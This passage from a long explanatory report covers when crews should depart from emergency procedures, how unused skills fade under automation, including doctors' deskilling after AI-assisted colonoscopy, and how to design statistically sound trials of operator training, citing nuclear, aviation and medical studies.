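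At the time, plants had a separate procedure for each named accident, such as a broken steam pipe. A crew had to work out what had gone wrong before it could choose a procedure, and a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong steps. After the accident, the US regulator required plants to rewrite their emergency procedures so that crews could start from symptoms.

In the version for plants designed by Westinghouse, crews check readings and follow the branch that matches them. They also watch six safety functions, including core cooling and the plant's ability to get rid of its heat. If one of these is in serious danger, the crew turns to a procedure for restoring it, whatever caused the problem. Procedures for particular kinds of accident still exist, but crews reach them by following the readings.

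This removes the need to diagnose before acting, and it works much better when several faults occur at once. Operators still have to interpret readings, because one symptom can have two causes that call for different actions. Falling pressure may mean that the reactor is leaking, or only that the crew has cooled it and the water has contracted.

### What nuclear crews still had to work out

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested how crews manage with such procedures. Up to 11 crews at each of two US plants faced two emergencies in realistic simulators during regular refresher training, giving 38 runs to analyse.

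In the first emergency, water leaked from the high-pressure reactor circuit into a low-pressure cooling system. Some of it escaped through a relief valve into a tank inside containment, the sealed building around the reactor. The tank burst and set off radiation alarms there, so the readings pointed to the procedure for a leak inside containment, although the original leak was elsewhere.

At one plant, that procedure eventually called for crews to find and isolate the leak but didn't explain how. Eight of the 11 crews worked out that one leak explained all the symptoms, while two believed they had two separate leaks. The other plant had a procedure for the right kind of leak, but crews could not always get to it, because the branch they took depended on which readings had appeared by the time they reached each step. Better wording can fix a vague step, but writing a procedure that allows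 for every possible timing is much harder.

In the second emergency, the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. A relief valve on the pressuriser also leaked while its indicator showed it closed, much as happened at Three Mile Island. At one plant, crews restored the water by an unusual route and then returned to their earlier procedure, where two steps now required judgement.

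The first step was to close the valves the crews had just used to restore the water. All eight crews that reached this step correctly skipped it. The guide to the procedures had warned that crews might need to use judgement to avoid undoing a repair.

The second was to start safety injection, which pumps emergency water into the reactor, if pressure was below a set limit. All seven crews that reached this step found the pressure below the limit but skipped the injection because they believed they had caused the drop by cooling the plant. Five crews were right, but in the other two runs the valve was still leaking and injection was needed.

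So crews skipped injection whether or not there was a leak, and their decisions at this step don't show that they could tell the two cases apart. There were only seven runs, and one of the two mistaken crews was unusual because everyone except its supervisor knew the scenario in advance. But the crews that skipped the step correctly may have been partly lucky.

Some crews did check carefully. One looked for other signs of a leak, such as radiation in containment, and pointed out that injection would cut off the water supply they had just restored. Another, facing a similar rule about the pressuriser's water level, agreed to start injection if they could not maintain that level. A third crew followed the same rule at once, although there was no leak. Roth and colleagues warn that needless injection could delay the recovery.

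Giving crews discretion in the written procedure did not help much either. At the other plant, a caution allowed crews to start injection by hand if conditions "degrade". Most crews did not realise that this left the decision to them, and waited until a reading crossed an explicit limit.

About one in ten crews in this study got the diagnosis wrong, and their cases are the study's best evidence for procedures. Roth and colleagues concluded that the procedures would eventually have led even these crews to prevent severe damage to the core, although conditions would have become much worse first. A crew that improvises from a wrong diagnosis has no such protection. The researchers designed these emergencies to expose gaps in the procedures, so their results can't show how often real crews meet such gaps.

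### Swissair 111 and United 232

Discussions of adherence often contrast two airline crews, one that kept to its checklists and one that had to invent a way to fly.

On the evening of 2 September 1998, the pilots of Swissair flight 111, an MD-11 flying from New York to Geneva, noticed an odd smell in the cockpit. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*, they saw some smoke and thought it came from the air conditioning. They turned towards Halifax, then agreed to fly out over the sea to dump fuel because the aircraft was heavy. They did not know that a fire was spreading above the ceiling. Thirteen and a half minutes after they noticed the smell, the aircraft's systems began to fail in quick succession. The plane hit the sea seven minutes later, killing all 229 people aboard.

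Dekker presents the captain as an example of rote rule-following. He writes that the copilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early, while the captain insisted on working through the checklists. But Dekker relied on a newspaper article from January 1999, before the board had published its findings. As pilots noted in a forum discussion, *SR111 report released*, the board later concluded that the crew never had enough time after the first smell to land at Halifax before the fire made the cockpit unusable, so a quicker descent would not have saved the flight.

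The pilots also had little sign of how serious the problem was. According to the board's summary, *Swissair 111 Investigation Report*, smoke probably stopped entering the cockpit for a while. If the smoke had come from the air conditioning, people might now cite the captain as a model of calm.

According to findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the checklist took 20 to 30 minutes to complete, and no regulation required a smoke checklist to be quick enough to keep a fire from taking hold. One step cut power to the cabin, which also stopped the fans that recirculated the air. According to *Swissair Flight 111*, an encyclopedia article that cites the official report, this let the fire spread towards the cockpit. A crew that cannot find the source of smoke should therefore head for a runway while working through the checklist, although this would not have been enough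 that night.

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, burst over Iowa. The fragments disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots with no working flight controls. The manufacturer had written no procedure for this because it considered such a failure practically impossible.

The crew began with the checklist for shutting down a failed engine. Captain Al Haynes later recalled that the first step was to close the throttle and the second was to shut a fuel lever, but neither would move. They cut off the fuel another way. An off-duty DC-10 instructor came forward and worked the throttles of the two remaining engines, and the crew steered by giving one engine more thrust than the other. They reached the airport at Sioux City 44 minutes after the failure. The aircraft broke up on landing and 112 people died, but 184 survived.

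The crew flew superbly, but their success is poor evidence that crews should improvise more. Haynes and his colleagues had no suitable procedure to abandon, and they could tell at once that the aircraft was not responding. They also had daylight and, like the Qantas 32 crew, an extra expert aboard. The NTSB later had other DC-10 pilots attempt the landing in a simulator and concluded that crews could not usefully be trained to do it. Most operators who have to decide whether to leave a procedure will be in a position more like that of the Swissair 111 crew, who faced a hidden danger and had a checklist that seemed to fit.

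### A test for leaving a procedure

A procedure works only if the situation is one that its authors had in mind, its steps have the effects they expected, and the crew can spare whatever those steps take away. If any of these assumptions fails, the crew has a reason to depart. An operator can therefore ask three questions:

1. *Do the entry conditions hold?* These are the conditions written in the procedure. A situation can meet them and still look nothing like the one the crew practised. On flight 447, the procedure for unreliable airspeed applied even though neither copilot called for it.
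2. *Has the expected effect appeared?* The operator needs to know what the step should change and how long that takes. A throttle that won't close is a clear failure, but a temperature that hasn't fallen after one minute may not be.
3. *Would the next step remove something still needed?* The nuclear crews' valves are an example. Time also counts, because a 30-minute checklist may use up the time a crew needs to land.

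If the procedure passes all three, the crew should follow it. A feeling that something is wrong is a reason to check the answers again, but not to skip a step. If a step fails, the crew should leave out as little as possible. The nuclear crews that skipped a step carried on with the rest of the procedure.

A crew that departs from a procedure also has to keep the system under control. They should choose actions they can undo, as long as those will work in time. They should also protect whatever the skipped step was meant to protect, by some other means if necessary.

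An operator who leaves out a step should tell the whole crew which step it is, why they are leaving it out, and what reading would make them return to it. Someone should also continue with the rest of the procedure. In the first nuclear emergency, six crews split up, with some members looking for the leak while the others continued with the procedure. They began cooling the plant down after 33 minutes on average, compared with 52 minutes for the ten crews that alternated between the two jobs. The researchers did not assign crews to these methods, so the faster crews may simply have been better.

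To use the test, operators need to know why each step exists. A pilot quoted in NASA's notes on emergency training survived a complex emergency with no time to open the checklist, and partly credited training that explained the reason for each step. Instructors can have trainees go through a procedure on paper and write beside each step what it assumes, what should happen next and how soon, and what it makes unavailable. If nobody can answer, the instructor should ask the people who wrote the procedure.

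### One failure, two temptations

Suppose a chemical reactor gives off heat, and a pump sends cooling water around it. The plant has a procedure for loss of cooling. Its entry condition is a low reading on the flow meter in the main cooling line, or a rise of three degrees in five minutes on both reactor thermometers. The steps are:

1. Stop feeding chemicals into the reactor.
2. Open the emergency water valve. The temperature should start to fall within five minutes.
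3. Start the standby pump. Flow in the main line should return within one minute.
4. Close the emergency water valve, to save the emergency supply.

The authors had a failed pump in mind. This time, debris has blocked a pipe that both pumps use.

The flow meter drops to zero, and both thermometers have risen four degrees in five minutes. The procedure's entry condition therefore holds even if the meter is broken. The meter has stuck twice this month, so an experienced operator is tempted to ignore it, depart from the procedure and keep production going, but that would be wrong. Stopping the feed loses an hour of production, and the crew can start it again.

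They carry out the first two steps. Three minutes later the temperature is still rising, and someone suggests injecting a chemical that would stop the reaction but ruin the batch. The steps aren't expected to take effect for another two minutes, and the injection can't be undone, so they wait, ready to inject if the temperature approaches its safety limit. After four minutes it starts to fall.

The standby pump starts, but a minute later the flow meter still reads zero. The meter could be stuck, so the operator checks the pressure just downstream of the pump. It is far above normal, which suggests water is not getting through. Closing the emergency valve would then remove the only cooling the reactor has, so step 4 fails the third question.

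The operator tells the crew, "I'm leaving the emergency water on because the main line looks blocked. We'll close it when the pressure and flow are back to normal." Step 4 was there to save water, which still matters because the emergency tank holds 12,000 litres and is losing 300 a minute. It will last 40 minutes from when the valve opened. If the crew has not cleared the main line by minute 30, they have to inject the chemical, which takes ten minutes to stop the reaction. Afterwards they report the skipped step so that the plant can add a check of the flow and pressure before it.

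No trial has compared operators who learned this test with operators who did not. Caution is warranted because general rules worsened control of complex faults in the trial where they improved diagnosis, and a crew busy answering questions may neglect the reactor. Trainees therefore need to practise the test until it takes little attention. Roth and colleagues recommend scenarios that make crews judge whether particular steps fit. They refer trainers to *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making* (Mumaw, Swatzier and colleagues, 1994) for methods of teaching such skills.

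An instructor should run each of these scenarios in two versions, so that trainees don't learn to always skip the step. In the second version of the reactor failure, the main pump has stopped, the standby pump works, and the flow meter really is stuck. The pressure after the pump is normal and the water leaving the reactor is cool, even in the main line. Closing the emergency valve is now correct, and a crew that leaves it open will drain the tank needlessly.

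## Keeping skills that automation seldom lets people use

An operator may learn to judge when a procedure no longer fits and then not need that judgement for years. Meanwhile the automation does most of the work, and as Bainbridge warned, people lose skills they don't use. But faded skill is only one reason an operator might take over badly.

The operator may have lost track of the situation. The captain of flight 447 had not seen the aircraft climb, and he could not have learned that it had from any amount of recent practice. He needed a quick account from his colleagues or a display of the last two minutes. Operators can also have the skill and know the situation but defer to an aid that is wrong. The Berlin experiments suggest that practice with failing aids reduces this problem, but an extra hour of hand-flying probably would not.

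Gan and Gan separate these three problems, and an instructor could do the same by running one kind of fault in three ways. In the first run, the operator gets a full briefing and works without the aid. An operator who fails here has lost the skill or never had it. In the second, the aid runs the system for an hour and then shuts down, so the operator has to catch up. In the third, the aid stays on and gives wrong advice. An operator who passes the first run but fails another doesn't need a refresher in finding faults.

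### Sixteen pilots without their automation

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested how years of automated flying had affected airline pilots. Sixteen volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines spent about five hours in a NASA simulator. They averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in aircraft with a computer that manages the route.

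The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a climb away from an abandoned approach, with different parts of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying skills had held up well, although only two of them said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows pilots which way to steer, turned off. During the arrival, pilots without either aid strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed 7 times out of 48, compared with 4 out of 48 on autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. They did worse in the busy climb, where they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

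Pilots had more trouble with the thinking tasks. They had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the route computer, then deal with three instrument faults after the researchers had secretly disabled the warnings that normally identify them.

| Task without the usual automation | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
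| Recognise the point for abandoning the approach | 7 of 16 |
| Fly the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Hold altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 |
| Hold heading with a faulty heading indicator | 6 of 16 |
| Avoid a stall warning with false speed readings | 15 of 16 |

Nearly all the pilots could still operate the old equipment, but they made mistakes keeping track of where they were and what came next. Four read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it.

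When the speed readings were false, as on flight 447, every pilot said something was wrong, and all but one diagnosed the problem. But eight pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, including one who did so 13 times.

Casner and colleagues had not tested these pilots earlier in their careers, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost. The thinking tasks may also have been harder from the start, and the copilot, who worked for the researchers, offered no advice. However, Casner and colleagues describe a classic study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer that found a similar pattern. After four months without flying, its pilots had kept most of their hand control, but their memory for procedures and other thinking skills had deteriorated significantly.

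About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the 747 pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). One possible explanation is that pilots lose these skills unless they follow along while the computer navigates. Another is that weaker pilots find it harder to concentrate. Sixteen pilots are too few to estimate either correlation precisely.

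Seven of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training. They did no better than the others, possibly because that training repeats a few familiar failures.

### How fast skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results on people who had learned a skill and then not used it. They lost practically no skill within a day of training, but after six months or more the average loss was over one standard deviation. Skill at thinking tasks declined more than skill at physical ones (1.15 standard deviations against 0.75), and accuracy declined more than speed (1.00 against 0.32).

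People also lost much less skill when researchers tested them under the conditions in which they had trained. The average loss was 0.94 standard deviations under the same conditions and 2.07 under different ones, although the second figure comes from only four results. A check in the familiar simulator may therefore overstate how well a skill would hold up in a real emergency.

An airline can't use these averages to decide when to schedule a refresher. The loss was about 1.5 standard deviations after one to two weeks but only 0.65 after one to three months. People don't regain a skill by waiting longer, so the difference probably arose because the studies at each interval used different tasks. Most of the results also came from laboratories. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later analysis of 111 results, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and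 no clear linear relationship with time.

A much larger analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), used 1,344 results from 457 reports. People who stopped using a skill lost half their gains from training after about 6.5 months when measured by accuracy, and after about 13 months when measured by speed. But the analysis covered only skills with a physical component. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, explains that reciting the right steps or recognising them in a test did not count. The figures are therefore a better guide to hand-flying than to skill at diagnosing faults, which may fade faster.

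Vlasblom, Pennings and colleagues (2020), in *Competence retention in safety-critical professions*, reviewed 40 articles to find out what predicts retention. The main factors were the quality of the initial training, later practice or refreshers, the complexity of the task, and personal factors. Beginners who did not practise after their training lost skill faster than beginners who did, and faster than people with mixed or little experience. However, 39 of the 40 articles were about medicine and one was about aviation. Vlasblom and colleagues called for more research on the best interval between refreshers.

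### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Doctors perform colonoscopies partly to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. An AI system can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Sánchez (2026) reviews the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Before the centres introduced AI, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After AI had become routine, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). A simple 95% interval for this fall of 6 percentage points runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger,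 because this calculation ignores that each doctor examined many patients.

The study was observational and compared two periods, so it cannot establish why detection fell. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. A comparison group of doctors who never used AI would have helped rule out such explanations. Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may have kept their skill but come to rely on the marker and searched less carefully without it. That habit might change much faster than a lost skill could return. Sánchez treats the finding as a signal that needs further testing, and *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, a comment published in February 2026, also advises caution.

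A Norwegian trial found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers measured how often 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 5,013 colonoscopies performed before, during and after a period with AI.

| Examinations in which doctors found a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
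|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed reliably between the first phase and the last. Both studies could still be right. The Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest polyps. The doctors also worked without AI throughout the last phase, so the average could hide a brief dip at the start. The experienced doctors' results are also compatible with a fall of about five percentage points. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The Norwegian trial had no comparison group either.

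AI may even help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better when they performed colonoscopies themselves. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

### Why a better aid can leave a weaker reserve

If unaided skill fades, an organisation has to decide how much of it to preserve. Gan and Gan model this decision for people who check work with an automated aid that is sometimes unavailable. In their model, some skill fades in every period, and the organisation can pay for practice and training.

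The model adds together the evidence an untrained person would notice, the evidence trained skill adds, and the evidence the aid adds. The more evidence there already is, the less any addition helps. If trained skill rises from one to two units on the model's scale, with false alarms held at 5%, detection rises from 59% to 68% with the weakest of three aids, but only from 99.4% to 99.6% with the strongest. When either aid is not working, the same increase in skill raises detection from 30% to 44%.

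An organisation with a strong aid therefore gains little from practice on ordinary days, and may let practice lapse. The table shows what happens in Gan and Gan's simulation when the aid fails after working normally for a long time.

| Aid | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the aid | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
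| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The simulated organisation bears the full cost of every missed error and anticipates the loss of skill. Over a long history that includes interruptions, people using the strongest aid miss 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for people using the weakest. But during the interruptions, people who normally use the strongest aid miss 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for those who use the weakest. Guaranteeing that people always catch at least half of the errors would raise the organisation's costs by about 15%.

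These results come from a model, and real people and aids may not fit it. For example, a tool that needs expert interpretation can make skill more valuable. The model also covers only skill that has faded, not how people defer to a working aid.

An organisation can't rely on retraining people after the aid fails, because training takes time. Suppose it loses 10% of its skill each month, and new training first helps four months after the failure. Existing skill must cover the month of the failure and the next three, by which time it has shrunk to 0.9³, or about 73%, of its starting level. The organisation therefore has to start with at least 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, times the skill it needs.

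Accepting more false alarms during the interruption reduces the trained skill needed at the start. In the model, catching 90% of errors takes 8.31 units of skill at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but 4.26 units at 20%.

Gan and Gan suggest requiring a minimum amount of checking without the aid, a regular test without it, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. US nuclear regulations already work this way. To keep a licence active, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning, and all licensed operators take an annual operating test.

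US airline pilots must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. The pilot flying flight 447 had landed much more often than that, but landings gave him no practice at flying by hand at cruising altitude. Gan and Gan would therefore base the minimum on what people can still detect in a test, rather than on hours worked.

### Working out a refresher interval

Suppose 90% of operators handle a certain fault correctly straight after training, and 70% do so six months later. The organisation wants to keep the figure at 80% or above. If the decay is exponential, the success rate falls by the same proportion every month:

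- success after *t* months = 0.9 × e^(−*kt*)
- *k* = ln(0.9 / 0.7) / 6 ≈ 0.042 per month
- time until success reaches 80% = ln(0.9 / 0.8) / *k* ≈ 2.8 months

The organisation should then schedule a refresher about every 12 weeks.

These success rates are invented for illustration, and two measurements are not enough to determine the shape of the curve. The success rate would reach 80% after three months if it fell in a straight line, but after 2.2 months if it fell quickly at first and levelled off at 60%.

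The number of people tested makes a much larger difference. If the 70% came from 20 operators, the refresher would be due anywhere from five weeks to more than a year after training, even if the 90% starting rate were exactly right. With 200 operators, the range narrows to between two months and a little over four.

To measure how quickly its operators lose their skills, a training programme could randomly assign them to return after one, three, six or nine months. Each operator should take only one test, on an unfamiliar version of the fault and before any refresher, because repeated tests would give them practice and hide the decay. The programme should also record how much relevant practice each operator has had at work, and plot separate curves for controlling the system and diagnosing faults.

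A small organisation may need to pool its results with others. It should also repeat the measurement after later refreshers, because people who have practised a skill more may lose it more slowly. People also lose skills at different rates, and ten Hove et al. (2022) are studying how to predict skill decay so that each person can get refreshers at the right time.

### What each remedy costs

Simulator sessions are the safest way to practise rare faults, but they need equipment and instructors and take operators away from their work. With the invented figures above, operators need about 4.3 sessions a year to keep success at 80%, or about 2.8 to keep it at 75%. Some sessions could also be cheaper, since Casner and colleagues point to evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain thinking skills. An airline could then reserve its full simulators for tasks in which pilots need to feel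 how the aircraft responds.

Regular work without the aid needs no extra equipment, but the organisation loses whatever the aid would have contributed. On a quiet flight in good weather, the loss is small because the other pilot and the warning systems are still there. According to Gan and Gan, the FAA began encouraging airlines to build manual flying into normal operations in 2013, but government auditors found three years later that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Pilots also have to switch off the right aids. Casner and colleagues think steering by the flight director's instructions probably isn't enough to keep pilots good at scanning their instruments.

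In medicine, working without AI to maintain skills may harm patients. Sánchez describes a trial in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If doctors at such a hospital did one examination in ten without AI, they would find adenomas in about 14 fewer of every 1,000 patients. They could instead search each section of the bowel unaided and then search it again with the AI on, which would take longer but still give patients the benefit of the AI.

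Rotating staff between more and less automated posts can give them months of real practice. But staff need some retraining at each move, and they may arrive knowing little about the current state of the plant. Rotation also works only if somebody still does the job by hand.

When there is little of this work, a manager can give it to fewer people. If there are 1,000 cases a year to check without the aid, 20 people can do 50 each, or five people can do 200 each. The five will probably stay sharper, but one of them has to be available whenever the aid fails. A hospital or control room may be able to arrange that, but the crew of an airliner over the Atlantic can't call in a specialist, so both pilots at the controls need to keep the skill.

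## Testing whether the training works

An airline that pays for varied practice, debriefs and refreshers needs to know whether they make its pilots better at handling a failure they have never seen. Published research offers limited help. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Pilot training review* (2017) found few studies of whether the training techniques then in use worked. Its companion literature review noted that many papers described a problem, such as startle or poor monitoring, and recommended training for it without designing any. Researchers have run useful trials since those literature searches were done in 2015, but mostly with a few dozen pilots, and a trial of somebody else's course can't show how well an airline's own instructors teach.

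### New faults and new principles

A held-out scenario, one that trainees have neither practised nor heard about, can require them to apply a principle they learned to a new case or to use one the training left out. Suppose pilots have practised with blocked speed probes and learned to compare the displayed speed with nose angle and thrust. The same comparison would expose a failed display computer during a descent. To find a fuel leak, they would need a principle they weren't taught, which is to check whether the fuel burned and the fuel remaining add up to what they took off with.

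A trial should include both the display fault and the leak. If trained pilots do better only on the display fault, as the Delft result would suggest, the airline should claim only that it has taught the principle. If they also do better on the leak, they may have learned something more general, such as a habit of checking one reading against another.

The planner can easily mislabel a scenario as "unrelated" when the trained principle helps to solve it. To prevent this, two engineers who did not design the course could write down, before the trial, what a pilot must know to solve each scenario. The planner should drop any scenario on which they disagree.

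### A fair comparison

Pilots may do better after a course than before it because the second test was easier or because they learned from taking the first. The trial therefore needs a randomly assigned comparison group that spends the same number of hours in the same simulator on the airline's usual exercises. Gillen's untrained crews got no extra practice, so his trial could not separate the effect of the training's content from the effect of additional practice.

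Graders should not know who had which training, because an instructor who believes in a course may see the improvement he hopes for. They can work from recordings, although a trained crew may reveal its training by reciting a routine aloud. One solution is to score the aircraft's movements from flight data before listening to the crew.

Noticing, diagnosing and acting need separate scores. The time a pilot takes to first question a reading measures noticing. For diagnosis, the pilot can name the cause and state how likely it is to be correct, which also gives a calibration score. For acting, flight data can show how long the aircraft spent outside safe limits.

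A single overall grade can hide what the training did. In the COOL trial, the trained pilots did worse than the others at immediate control but better at later decisions. Averaging the three scores gives nearly the same result for both groups, 54.7% for the trained pilots and 54.0% for the others.

However, using several scores makes a false positive more likely. With three independent measures and a 5% significance threshold for each, training that has no effect has a 14% chance of appearing to help or harm on at least one. The planner should therefore choose one main measure before the trial starts.

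Both groups also need a second test some months later. If everyone gets scenario A first and scenario B later, and B is harder, the lower scores will look like forgetting. Giving half of each group the scenarios in the opposite order solves this.

### How many operators a trial needs

Suppose half of an airline's pilots can handle the held-out fault now, and the airline hopes new training will raise that to 70%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large, which statisticians call 80% power. It also accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. Each group then needs *n* pilots:

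*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ are 0.5 and 0.7, and *m* is their average, 0.6. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% power.

- first part: 1.96 × √0.48 ≈ 1.358
- second part: 0.84 × √0.46 ≈ 0.570
- *n* = (1.358 + 0.570)² / 0.2² ≈ 93

The trial needs about 186 pilots in total. If they fly in pairs, it needs about 186 crews, because each crew produces one result. By comparison, the Delft experiment had ten pilots in each group, and Gillen's study had about 20 crews.

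With 20 pilots per group, a trial has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 70%. It could reliably detect a rise to about 90%, which few courses will achieve. When a trial this small finds a significant difference near these success rates, the observed gap is usually 30 points or more, which overstates a true gap of 20. Detecting a smaller rise, from 50% to 60%, takes about 387 pilots per group.

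### What one organisation can do

An airline can learn more from each pilot by recording how well they did instead of only whether they passed. If performance follows a normal curve, a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 70% is a shift of 0.52 standard deviations. Detecting that shift in a continuous score takes about 57 pilots per group. Testing everyone before the training also helps, because it shows who was already good. If pilots' scores before and after have a correlation of 0.6, the number needed per group is multiplied by 1 − 0.6², which reduces it to about 37.

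Most airlines can't train all their pilots at once, so they can compare those who have been trained with those still waiting. Suppose an airline has 120 pilots and can train 30 every six months. It draws lots to decide the order and, at each six-monthly check, tests every pilot on a new scenario that was not used in training.

| Check | Pilots already trained | Pilots still waiting |
|---|---|---|
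| First | 0 | 120 |
| Second | 30 | 90 |
| Third | 60 | 60 |
| Fourth | 90 | 30 |
| Fifth | 120 | 0 |

At each check, the airline compares trained pilots with those still waiting for training, so a hard scenario affects both groups. If pilots are scored only as pass or fail, the third check has about a 61% chance of detecting a rise in the pass rate from 50% to 70%. The second and fourth checks increase that chance, though by less than separate trials would, because the same pilots take part. Later checks also show how well the first pilots to be trained have kept the skill.

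The airline should draw lots for individual pilots rather than whole bases. With only four bases, a single unusually good base could produce the entire result. But trained pilots may pass on what they learned to colleagues still waiting for training, which would make the training look less useful than it is.

Several airlines can pool their results if they use the same scenarios and scoring, but they have to compare trained with untrained pilots within each airline first. Suppose the training is useless. At one airline, 80% of pilots succeed, including 24 of 30 trained pilots and 8 of 10 untrained ones. At a second airline, 40% succeed, including 4 of 10 trained pilots and 12 of 30 untrained ones. If the airlines simply add up their numbers, 28 of 40 trained pilots (70%) succeed, compared with 20 of 40 untrained ones (50%). The whole difference comes from the first airline having better pilots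 and training more of them.

### A trial on paper

The FAA-funded project that included interviews with 50 pilots about surprises also produced a 113-page plan for testing training in a simulator, *Human-in-the-Loop Method to Test the Effectiveness of Training Pilot Responses*. The plan covers what to vary, which skills to measure, how to choose scenarios, how to run the sessions and how to score the pilots.

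The table applies those headings to the four-hour session on nose angle, thrust and speed. The entries are illustrative and do not come from the plan.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| What to vary | Half the pilots, chosen by lot, take the new session; the others spend four hours on the usual exercises |
| What to measure | Time until the pilot questions a reading, the cause the pilot names, and time outside safe limits (the main measure) |
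| Which scenarios | A failed display computer, a fuel leak, and a flight with no fault |
| When to test | One week and six months after training, with two versions of each fault in an order that varies between pilots |
| How to score | Two graders work separately from recordings, without knowing who had which training |

The flight with no fault is there to catch false alarms.

The grant produced three reports: a literature review, the interview study and this plan. None of them includes results from a trial, and it is unclear whether anyone has since run one based on the plan.

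### Nine competencies

Airlines already grade their pilots, and many outside the United States do so under competency-based training and assessment (CBTA). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, introduced CBTA in 2006 along with a new type of airline pilot's licence. Instructors grade general abilities as well as set manoeuvres such as a stall recovery. FlightGlobal lists nine competencies. Three are about flying the aircraft: controlling its path by hand, controlling its path through the automation, and following procedures. Four are about thinking: application of knowledge, situational awareness, workload management, and problem solving and decision making. The other two, communication and leadership with teamwork, are about working with the crew.

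Each competency has a set of "observable behaviours" that an instructor looks for. For workload management, these include delegating tasks and checking that they get done, recovering from interruptions, and showing self-control. In a common European method, the instructor gives a grade from 1 to 5 based on how many of the relevant behaviours the pilot showed, how often, and whether the flight stayed safe.

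Evidence-based training uses these competencies in pilots' regular refresher training. ICAO's *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (2013) sets out a three-year cycle of simulator sessions in which instructors first evaluate the crew, then train them in critical manoeuvres, and then develop their competencies in longer scenarios. The "evidence" is data from accidents, incidents, ordinary flights and training that planners use to choose which threats to train for, not evidence that the training works.

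In arguing for CBTA, Mike Miller, who directs commercial training engineering at Boeing Global Services, told FlightGlobal that a pilot who manages workload well during an electrical or hydraulic problem should be able to do the same in a failure nobody had thought of. That is plausible for delegating tasks or recovering from an interruption, but much less so for problem solving, which depends on what the pilot knows about the particular system. A trial with both kinds of held-out scenario could test Miller's claim.

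### Whether graders agree

Competency grades mean little if they depend on which instructor gives them. In a 2023 ICAO survey, airlines and training organisations named getting instructors to agree as one of their main problems. A July 2025 paper to ICAO's Assembly by the United States and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) describes that survey and an informal one, in which IFALPA's pilots and instructors reported that grading varied within airlines as well as between them. Instructors also found it too complicated to grade throughout a whole simulator session.

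These surveys show that people in the industry are worried, but they don't measure how much instructors disagree. An airline can do that by having its instructors grade the same recordings separately. The percentage of matching grades is a poor measure, because instructors who pass nearly everyone will agree by chance. If two instructors each pass 90% of crews at random, they will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

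kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two instructors agree on 90% of crews, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is less than half of the possible improvement over chance.

Poor grading also means a trial needs many more pilots. Suppose graders mark 15% of successful performances as failures and 15% of failed ones as successes. A true success rate of 50% would still be measured as 50%, but one of 70% would be measured as 64%. Detecting that smaller gap takes about 195 pilots per group instead of 93.

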